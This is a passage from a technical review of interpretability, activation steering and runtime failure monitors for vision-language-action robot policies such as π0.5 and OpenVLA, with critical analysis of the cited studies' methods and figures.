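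Rogers and colleagues used EigenCAM, which makes a heatmap from the first principal component of the last layer's activations, the main pattern of variation in them. It needs no gradients, so it suits compiled models, but it ignores the class score and so tends to mark the most prominent object whether or not that object explains the label. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the software fixes it, a slight change in the activations can swap the heatmap's bright and dark areas. That might account for some of the largest differences between heatmaps. The method is at least fast, adding 10 milliseconds on a PC to the 13 that quantised MobileNetV2 took to classify an image.

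Chung, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, found that heatmaps often drifted away from the relevant object when models were quantized to 4 bits. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on 500 ImageNet images, using Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. LRP's heatmaps changed the least of the three.

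Chung and colleagues rounded the networks one layer at a time, from input to output. Rounding the early layers damaged the heatmaps most, although the largest errors in the activations appeared later. They suggest keeping early layers at higher precision. The rounding order may explain part of this result, because a heatmap that has already changed a lot has less similarity left to lose. Rounding each layer on its own would be a cleaner test. They use "fidelity" to mean similarity to the original heatmap, so their results don't show whether the new heatmaps were faithful to the quantised networks.

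### Chips that compute explanations

Finer heatmaps, which assign a value to every pixel, need a backward pass through the whole network. Software such as PyTorch normally stores the activations of every layer for this pass. *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) found that computing an explanation requires storing much less, because it doesn't update the weights.

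For each input to a ReLU, the backward pass needs one stored bit, which records whether the input was positive. For each pooling output that keeps the largest of four numbers, it needs two bits, which record which number was largest. One small test network has 12,288 pooling outputs and one ReLU layer of 128 numbers that needs its bits stored, so the total is 2 × 12,288 + 128 = 24,704 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. Storing the activations would take 3.4 million bits. This memory saving depends on the ReLU, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 use smoother functions whose slope varies with the input, and one bit isn't enough to record it.

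The backward pass through a convolution is also a convolution, with the filters rotated and the input and output channels exchanged, so Bhat and colleagues could use the same arithmetic circuits for the forward and backward passes. They designed the system for three FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Adding a heatmap raised the time per image from 43.5 to 66.8 milliseconds on the smallest FPGA and from 15.3 to 26.4 milliseconds on the largest. These times come from simulations with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the team didn't measure energy.

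A group at the Korean university KAIST went on to make a physical chip, described in *A 26.55TOPS/W Explainable AI Processor with Dynamic Workload Allocation* (2023). The chip compresses heatmaps and gradients and discards small gradients, so less data travels to and from external memory. It generates 367 heatmaps a second for ResNet-34 and reaches 26.55 trillion operations per joule.

Other researchers have adapted explanations to existing accelerators. In *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Pan and Mishra (2023) ran several methods on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. They report that, on average, these were 39 times faster and 69 times more energy-efficient than earlier techniques. In *ApproXAI*, Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025) present XAIedge, a system for edge devices with TPUs that saves power by using circuits that calculate approximately. They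 report faster explanations and twice the energy efficiency of existing hardware that calculates exactly, with comparable accuracy.

| Work | What ran | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | Simulated designs for three FPGAs | 26 to 67 ms per image, with classification | Not measured |
| *A 26.55TOPS/W Explainable AI Processor with Dynamic Workload Allocation* | A manufactured chip | 367 heatmaps a second | 26.55 trillion operations per joule |
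| Ćojbašić and colleagues | A Jetson and a Raspberry Pi with a Hailo | Relative speeds only | Both boards within 5 to 25 watts |

Measurements on real devices are scarce in other fields too. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* found that only a small proportion of studies measured their models on actual microcontrollers or industrial edge devices. A camera that needs only a coarse heatmap when something goes wrong probably doesn't need special hardware, since CAM can reuse feature maps the classifier has already computed. A dedicated chip makes more sense for a device that needs a detailed heatmap for every video frame.

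## What researchers have found inside robot policies

Researchers study a robot policy's activations to find out what it represents, such as the gripper's height or the object the robot is about to grasp, because heatmaps don't show this. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with VLAs, mostly π0.5 and related models, and four of them changed a policy's movements by changing its activations.

### Image, word and action positions

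At each layer, a VLA computes an activation for every position in its input. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used PyTorch hooks to record these activations from π0.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Each of the model's three camera slots has 256 positions, one per image patch, and the text adds about 21 more. In the version they studied, the action expert has another 50 positions, one for each future action. They recorded only the last of the action expert's ten refinement steps.

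Each activation starts as a description of one image patch, word or action. Attention then lets the positions exchange information, but they remain different. Swann and colleagues found one feature that responded to nouns in the instruction but not at all to images from the two cameras. Action positions also differ from one another, since the first might be part of the approach and the last part of closing the gripper.

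Swann and colleagues estimate that recording every position in a single layer would take about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 episodes, so in most of their experiments they averaged all positions at each moment into one vector. There are 768 image positions and about 21 text positions, so images make up 97% of that average and a single word about 0.1%.

### Neurons that match words

Häon and colleagues, whose steering experiments came up earlier, found their neurons without any robot data. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

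output = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the layer's input, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is a vector of learned weights. Each wᵢ has as many entries as the model's final activation, which the model converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied the same conversion to each wᵢ and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For one OpenVLA neuron, these were variants of "up". In π0, recognisable patterns among these tokens were about as common as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0 outputs only movements.

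To amplify a neuron whose activation would have been 0.5, they could fix it at 10, which changed the layer's output by 9.5wᵢ.

In simulation, researchers steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. Amplifying "fast" neurons moved the gripper 28% further on average than amplifying "slow" ones, but this doesn't show how either group compares with the unsteered policy. The difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 times the typical spread between attempts, so in at least one comparison the "fast" neurons seem to have moved the gripper slightly less than the "slow" ones.

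Amplifying "up" neurons in the later half of the model produced an average displacement of 0.086, compared with 0.007 for those in the earlier half. These displacements are along the y axis, but other researchers use z for height in the same simulator, so it's unclear whether they measure upward movement.

Häon and colleagues tested π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm after fine-tuning it on demonstrations with varied heights and speeds. Amplifying six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten attempts, while amplifying "high" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the computer calculated the movements the steered model would have made. Amplifying "slow" neurons shortened these calculated movements, but this doesn't show that it would slow a robot in a closed loop. Amplifying random neurons had little effect.

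Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the method with OpenVLA on a physical robot. Steering could change the robot's behaviour, but it transferred inconsistently.

### Steering with a probe

A probe trained on labelled robot data gives more control. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained linear probes on the averaged activations of OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The probes explained 81 to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but much less of the variation in the commanded movements. The three π0 models can receive the arm's state as an input, so their high scores for position are unsurprising, but OpenVLA has to infer the state from an image.

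They then used the probe to steer. If its estimate e is above an allowed maximum, the smallest change to the averaged activation that corrects it is

u = (maximum − e) w / ‖w‖²

where w is the probe's weight vector. Suppose w is (0.3, 0.4), the estimated lift is 0.15 metres and the maximum is 0.10. Then u is −0.05 × (0.3, 0.4) / 0.25, or (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the estimate by exactly 0.05. The program adds u to every position, and adds nothing when the estimate is already within bounds.

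This guarantees only that the probe's estimate is acceptable, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested π0.5's behaviour in a closed loop. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Changed prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full mug by its handle (real arm) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
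| Put a banana, not a fork, in a blender (real arm) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Put a glass bowl, not a plastic one, in an oven (real arm) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The simulated test covered 100 starting positions, and each real test had 50 attempts per method. In the blender and oven tests, the robot only had to handle the right object, not finish the task. Clipping the robot's commands also worked well for a simple height limit, so probe steering is more useful for choices that are hard to express as limits on movement.

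The steering added about 1% to the model's running time. An application can't compute u in advance and pass it to a compiled engine, because u depends on an activation that the engine computes during the same call. The developer would have to compile the probe and the correction into the engine.

### Readable information that a policy doesn't use

Probes alone can't show whether a policy uses the information they detect, so researchers also steer the policy by changing its activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q, and the policy's movement is 2p. A probe can read q perfectly, even though changing q has no effect on the movement.

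Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, identified the robot's task from the last layer of π0.5's language model with 68.9% accuracy. But when Swann and colleagues added random SAE directions to that layer's output, the arm's movement didn't change, probably because the action expert uses values computed inside each layer and nothing uses the last layer's output. A monitor based on progress probes could still use that layer, but steering there would be pointless.

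Whether a policy uses information can also depend on the task. In all five VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied, a probe could identify the type of prompt, such as a correct instruction or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in 96% of attempts at LIBERO's Object tasks. It succeeded in only 12% at the Goal tasks, where different goals share one scene. The policy seems to need the instruction only when the scene doesn't reveal the task. In a test of negative instructions, π0.5 performed the task it was told not to do in 29 of 30 attempts.

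Steering tests also have limits. If switching off a feature has no effect, the policy may have the same information elsewhere. Grant and colleagues switched off single SAE features and found no effect in 28% of concept-task combinations for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and in 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute this to concepts being spread over several features. A large effect can also mislead if the change pushes activations far outside their normal range.

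### Finding where the instruction matters

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers through which the instruction affects the movement. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text. They then ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the altered instruction while replacing one action-expert layer's activations with those from the original. This is called activation patching, and its effect is

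effect = error with the replacement − error without it

The error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the direction from the starting noise to the demonstrated actions. A large fall in error means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

GR00T and π0.5 reacted little when the instruction used more general wording or named objects that weren't in the scene. They reacted strongly when the instruction was missing, and especially when it reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". In GR00T, the effect was mainly in early layers that read from the language model at regular intervals. In π0.5, it was in the earliest layers and some later ones.

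These tests measure single predictions, so they don't show how errors would build up in a closed loop. Grant and colleagues found that naming the wrong object reduced the older GR00T N1.5's success on the Object tasks from 93% to 50%.

Wulff and Cangelosi also tried a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every layer at once. It agreed closely with activation patching for GR00T but not for π0.5. Activation patching is easier to run on a compiled engine because it doesn't need gradients. The steering inputs described earlier can do the patching, with m set to 1 and c set to a recorded activation.

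### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then ran the policy on a different task in a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In π0.5, they replaced the activations at all 50 action positions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They then checked whether the resulting movements were closer to those of the recorded task or the new one, leaving out near-ties.

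| Policy | More like the recorded task | Success at the current task |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result would resemble the recorded task about half the time by chance, and random vectors of the same size gave 45.5% in π0.5. The figures for GR00T and SmolVLA are therefore better evidence that the replacement disrupts these policies than that it redirects them. X-VLA's figure should also be read with caution because 60% of its steps were near-ties.

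The experiment also worked on a physical UR10e arm running a fine-tuned π0.5. When the prompt asked for a soft toy to go in a bowl, replacing the model's activations with those from a block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 attempts. The reverse replacement made it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26. Without a replacement, the arm never did the other task in 49 attempts. Grant and colleagues then moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 attempts the arm went to the recorded position instead of the object.

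This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. The replacement in π0.5 included the output of the action expert's last layer, which left almost no later computation where the new camera images could affect the movement. Even a policy that normally tracks objects well would repeat its old movements under these conditions. Without the replacement, the policy did go to the moved object. The experiment shows that the last layers contain a nearly finished movement, but not that the policy ignores its camera images.

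Behavioural tests are better evidence that policies depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after researchers moved the objects slightly.

### Are most features memorised?

Swann and colleagues used SAEs with about 2,000 features per layer to study whether a policy learns general skills or memorises particular demonstrations. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it was tied to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They compared two datasets, LIBERO and the more varied DROID, which contains demonstrations from real robots in many places.

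| Policy and demonstrations | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Some of the general features were clearly useful for steering the robot. One became active when the gripper was above an object, and strengthening it made the simulated robot hover there without grasping. Strengthening another, associated with carrying, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each effect appeared in three tasks, but Swann and colleagues don't give success rates. Many other features that were easy to interpret had weak or unpredictable effects.

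The high share of memorised features depends partly on how they were classified. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it was

score = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

where o is the average number of separate bursts of activity per episode, c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, a is its average strength, and r is the relative length of each burst. A positive score means general. A feature that fires once in every episode scores −0.51 before the last two terms, so it would usually count as memorised despite appearing everywhere. This happened to a feature for the arm's starting position, which was active in 73% of episodes and scores −1.02.

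The formula for DROID is different, and the same once-per-episode feature would score 1.32 under it before the last two terms and could count as general. Some of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the formulas. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features, especially in DROID.

#### The dispute over averaging

Another possible problem is that Swann and colleagues averaged activations over action positions, which can lose the order of the movements. Suppose a number in the activation is +1 at positions where the gripper should be open and −1 where it should be closed. Its average is 0 whether the gripper is open for 25 actions and then closed for 25, or closed first and then open.

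Grant and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing a policy's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that either treated each position separately or used averages.

| Policy | Success, separate positions | Success, averages |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Averaging severely damaged π0.5 even though the SAE reproduced over 95% of the variation in its input. The damage was severe in only two of the five policies, although Wulff and Cangelosi cite the work as showing that averaging destroys information needed for action. The damage also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the model. When Grant and colleagues added it as a correction to the original activations, the damage disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT. They don't list π0.5 among the policies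 that recovered.

This doesn't refute the finding that most features are memorised. The π0.5 features that Swann and colleagues counted came from the language model's image and text positions, whereas Grant and colleagues averaged the 50 action positions. Replacing an activation with an average is also much more destructive than reading the average. Buurmeijer and colleagues read averages too, but they added the same correction to every position, which preserved the differences between positions.

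Averaging could still inflate the memorised share. Images dominate the average and much of the scene stays the same throughout an episode, so features that identify a scene may stand out more than features that respond to brief events. When Swann and colleagues instead kept one vector per camera and one per word, they still found fewer than ten general features per layer. This suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation, although each camera's vector still averaged 256 patches. A better test would train SAEs on individual positions from the same demonstrations and apply one classification rule to both datasets.

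### The computers and robots in these studies

None of the five studies reports examining a quantised, compiled policy on a robot's own computer.

| Study | Computer that ran the policy | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | H100 for simulation, A4500 for the robot | Yes, a UR5 arm |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | RTX 5090 | Yes, the DROID arm, as well as simulation |
| Grant and colleagues | A100, RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs | Yes, a UR10e arm, but mostly simulation |
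| Swann and colleagues | Stanford's Marlowe cluster for several experiments | Simulation at first |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Not used to control a robot | No, recorded demonstrations |

All the GPUs named here are made for data centres, workstations or desktop computers. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues have since steered π0.5's choice of object on a real robot arm.

The numerical precision is harder to establish. Häon, Swann, Buurmeijer and their colleagues don't state it, and neither do Grant and colleagues, though they list their GPUs. Wulff and Cangelosi describe their two models without mentioning quantisation.

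Buurmeijer and colleagues' mug test would be worth repeating on a deployed model, because it has a clear outcome and needs only a probe and a small correction. A team could run it on the quantised engine, first with the original probe and then with a retrained one, as in the comparison of image encoders described earlier.

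## Monitors that read a robot policy's activations as it works

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a model as it runs and raises an alarm when the model appears to be failing. The robot can then stop, or a person can take over. The five monitors in this section read activations that the robot policy has already computed, so they add little delay. The best detect almost every failure in simulation, but their results on physical robots vary widely.

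### From activations to an alarm

The monitors share a common procedure:

1. Each time the policy runs, copy the activations from one or more layers.
2. Reduce them to a single number, the failure score.
3. Compare the score with a threshold that engineers have set using successful attempts.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

Suppose engineers accept a false alarm in at most 5% of successful attempts. They collect n successful attempts that were not used to train the monitor and record the highest score in each. A statistical method called conformal prediction then sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 100 attempts, k is 96, so four attempts scored above the threshold. With 20 attempts, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score. One odd attempt can then push the threshold so high that the monitor misses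 most failures.

Seligmann and colleagues calibrated their failure detector, VLA-FAIL, on 20 attempts per task. On a task with blocks, one of its two scores separated failures from successes fairly well, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 3% of failures.

The 5% limit holds only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds on one group of tasks and tested them on another. In three of five settings, the false alarm rate was higher than the chosen rate.

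### Learning from failed attempts

SAFE, the monitor that Gu and colleagues built, learns from both successful and failed attempts. It takes an activation vector e from the policy's last layer at each step. In one version, a small network g converts this vector to a number, which the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

s = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

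Training raises this score throughout failed attempts and lowers it throughout successful ones. The total can still grow during a success, so the threshold changes with time. Another version uses an LSTM, a small network that carries information from one step to the next.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on a Franka robot arm running π0-FAST, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The version with the running total reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the tasks it had trained on, but 0.64 on three tasks left out of training. In simulation, the average on new tasks was 0.78.

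A monitor can score well on tests like these just by tracking how long an attempt has run. In LIBERO, a successful attempt ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so a score that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring every attempt at a task at the same moment, set by the length of the shortest one.

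After the first step in one simulated setting, SAFE had flagged 40% of the runs that later failed. Gu and colleagues present this as forecasting, but the monitor may have detected a difficult task or starting position. Such a warning could still be useful, although it would give no information about what the policy later did wrong.

SAFE's training labels are also crude. If a robot carries a carrot correctly for nine seconds and drops it in the tenth, SAFE treats all ten seconds as failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor on pairs of attempts instead, using the loss

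max(0, m − highest score in the failed attempt + highest score in the successful attempt)

where m is a chosen margin. Only the peak of the failed attempt has to exceed the peak of the successful one, so the nine good seconds can keep low scores. Another term in the loss raises the average score after the sharpest jump above the average before it.

Park and colleagues compared the two methods on an xArm 6 robot running π0.5. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm.

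| Tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, in training | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| Cubes, new | 0.914 | 0.797 |
| Kitchen, in training | 0.968 | 0.784 |
| Kitchen, new | 0.972 | 0.878 |

### Measuring the distance from normal

Collecting failures takes time and can damage a robot, so Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to work without them. One of its scores is the comparison with training data mentioned earlier, which measures how far the activation f before the output layer is from normal:

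distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average training activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. A deviation of 0.5 contributes 25 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.25 if it is 1. The monitor calculates this distance for every position in the action chunk and keeps the largest.

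The action expert starts from random noise, so Seligmann and colleagues use one fixed noise sample for the score. The choice of sample can affect the result a lot. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the distance score averaged 0.62 over three samples, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

VLA-FAIL's other score uses actions instead of activations. If a policy plans ten actions and the robot executes five, actions 6 to 10 of the old chunk cover the same moments as actions 1 to 5 of the new one. A policy that keeps changing its plan is probably in trouble. The monitor averages the disagreement between the two plans for the gripper's position, relative to how far the arm is moving, and smooths it:

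new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

The smoothing prevents an alarm over a single change of plan, but it also slows the score's response. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score takes seven calls to pass 0.5.

The alarm goes off if either score exceeds its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six physical-robot tasks, with roughly 80 attempts at each. The table gives their results for π0.5 as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures caught, and an area of 1 is perfect.

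| Task | Activation distance | Action disagreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

For this policy, action disagreement did better than the activation-based distance score on four tasks and equally well on a fifth, so reading activations added little accuracy. But Seligmann and colleagues found that the distance score typically raised the alarm earlier and was better at catching a policy that kept repeating the same attempt. Both scores can miss a policy that stops smoothly or doesn't follow its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the monitor alone for safety around people.

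### Estimating how much of the task remains

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) also train only on successful attempts. Their linear probe uses π0.5's activations, averaged over all positions, to estimate the share of the attempt that remains. At time t in an attempt lasting T seconds, that share is 1 − t/T. This formula labels every recorded moment without any human work.

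When the robot is working, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with a schedule. If successful attempts last μ seconds on average, the expected share remaining at time t is 1 − t/μ, so

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means the robot is behind schedule. Suppose μ is 20 seconds and the robot reaches a mug on time, after 8 seconds. It then fails to grasp the mug and keeps trying, so the probe's estimate stops falling.

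| Time | Estimated share remaining | Expected share remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 8 s | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 s | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 12 s | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 14 s | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the alarm goes off just after 13 seconds, about five seconds after the grasp stalls. If the robot had reached the mug two seconds early, the alarm would go off about seven seconds after the stall.

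This delay is far longer than the monitor's computation, which takes 0.026 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a desktop-class GPU, because the probe has only about 2,000 weights. In simulation, alarms came on average 60% of the way through an attempt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

The score also depends on elapsed time. In the example, the expected share after 26 seconds is −0.30, so the alarm goes off even if the probe correctly estimates that nothing remains to be done. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their monitor with a plain timer, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from the activations.

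#### Results on the physical robot

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on a Franka arm with 20 attempts at each of six tasks, half of them failures. They measured how well the score separated the moments after a failure from all other moments. They repeated the test with probes that had not been trained on the task being tested.

| Task | AUROC, task in training | AUROC, task left out |
|---|---|---|
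| Put down an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Take one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Put down an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 |

An AUROC of 0.26 is worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to affect the activations much. A robot that spills some beans may also finish pouring on schedule, so the score might not rise. But neither explanation shows why the monitor reached 0.84 on the same task when its probe was trained on other tasks. With only ten failures per task, either figure could be far from the monitor's true performance.

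The average is also uncertain. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 when all six tasks are in the training data, but the mean of the six task scores is 0.72. If the printed score of 0.26 is a misprint for 0.62, the mean would be exactly 0.78, but the other monitors' printed averages don't match their task scores either. More likely, they calculated one AUROC from all the tasks' moments together, though they don't say so.

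Progress probes rank first by the printed averages, but a method called logpZO ranks first by the plain means, with 0.76. It uses the same activations but trains a network to judge how typical they are of successful attempts. In the test with tasks left out, the printed averages do match the task scores, and progress probes score 0.81 to logpZO's 0.69.

### Splitting an alarm into named features

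The monitors discussed so far produce a score but no explanation. Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND to provide both. It uses SAEs trained on each position separately, which avoids the dispute over averaging described earlier.

In MIND, Ahmed and colleagues first list facts that a feature might represent, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They name a feature after one of these facts only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and only if this holds again on new attempts. When they trained two SAEs on OpenVLA from different random starting points, 81 to 83% of the named features appeared in both. A study of language models found only 4%, though the two studies counted matches differently.

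For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active now, how much of the time it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. These numbers form a vector z. The linear version of the alarm has the score s = w·z + w₀, where w holds one learned weight for each number. If z̄ is the average of z during successful attempts and s̄ is its score, then

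s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Each term is one number's contribution to the alarm. Suppose the monitor uses just three features, each with one number that gives the share of recent frames in which it was active:

| Feature | Usual value | Value now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes next | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0.3 | 0 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Bowl grasped | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | 2.0 |

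The score is 4.4 above normal, mostly because the policy kept preparing to close the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped. A language model turns records like this into short notes.

Real alarms are harder to attribute to a single cause. In one OpenVLA attempt, the largest contribution to the alarm, 32%, came from features that were inactive but are active in every ordinary frame. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%, and a forward movement contributed 13%.

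The contributions explain why the alarm went off, but not necessarily why the robot failed. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues held a feature named for movement in one direction at a high value. The arm then moved in that direction in 6% of steps, down from 36%, even though the feature predicted the movement well.

#### Simulation and the physical robot

MIND detected π0.5's failures almost perfectly in simulation but not on a physical Franka arm. Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that used the full activations without a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

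| Setting | Failed attempts | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 77 of 165 | 0.991 (0.980 to 1.000) | 0.988 (0.973 to 0.999) |
| Robot, pot and lid on a stove | 11 of 19 | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) | 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93) |
| Robot, stacking cups | 14 of 22 | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.85) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. All four intervals for the physical robot include 0.5, so those results are compatible with guessing. The 0.991 in simulation came from a monitor based on decision trees, so the linear alarm's exact split into contributions doesn't apply to it.

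Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results on the robot to short recordings. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of their frames showed the failure. In simulation, OpenVLA's failed attempts ran to the time limit, and 64 to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. The small number of attempts on the robot doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the researchers cut the OpenVLA data to the same number.

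This explanation is plausible, but it makes the simulation results less reassuring, because on a real robot an alarm may be most useful in the first two seconds after a mistake. Ahmed and colleagues had specified several other versions of the monitor before fitting any, and the best one for the stove task reached 0.84. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Choosing the best of several versions on so few attempts probably overstates how well the monitor works.

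#### How often the diagnosis is right

The notes usually describe the record correctly. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, the hold, the placing and the motion matched the features. But the notes rarely named the right type of failure:

| Setting | Language model | Simple rule, same record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 15 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| π0.5, simulation | 33% | 36% |
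| π0.5, robot with stove | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On the cup task, the language model identified the right type for 4 of 10 failures, but described at most 2 of 8 successful attempts as normal. A better language model probably wouldn't help much, because a simple rule did about as badly with the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor results to the list of facts, which doesn't cover the stages that separate one type of failure from another. On the stove task, for example, features for holding the lid sometimes fired briefly even though the robot never grasped it. The notes can help an engineer decide what to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to treat as findings.

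### Watching from outside

A monitor that uses only camera images or actions works with any policy, without access to its activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on six simulated tasks, some of this kind and some that read activations. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for separating failed attempts from successful ones, first with all six tasks in the training data and then on tasks left out of it.

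| Monitor | What it uses | Trained on failures? | Time | All tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, running total | Activations | Yes | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Images | No | 7.3 ms | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Images | Yes | 550 ms | 0.922 | Not tested |
| ACE | Actions | No | 1.1 ms | 0.793 | 0.843 |
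| STAC | Actions | No | 0.40 ms | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The image version of FAIL-Detect learns what successful attempts look like, so a new task can seem abnormal even when the robot is doing it well. ACE measures how widely the policy's possible actions vary, a measure that depends less on the scene. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, was about as accurate as the activation monitors but thousands of times slower.

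ACE and STAC both need the policy to generate several possible action chunks for the same images. The times for both methods probably leave out the extra time this takes, which is large. Gu and colleagues found that generating ten chunks instead of one took π0 1.52 times as long and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long.

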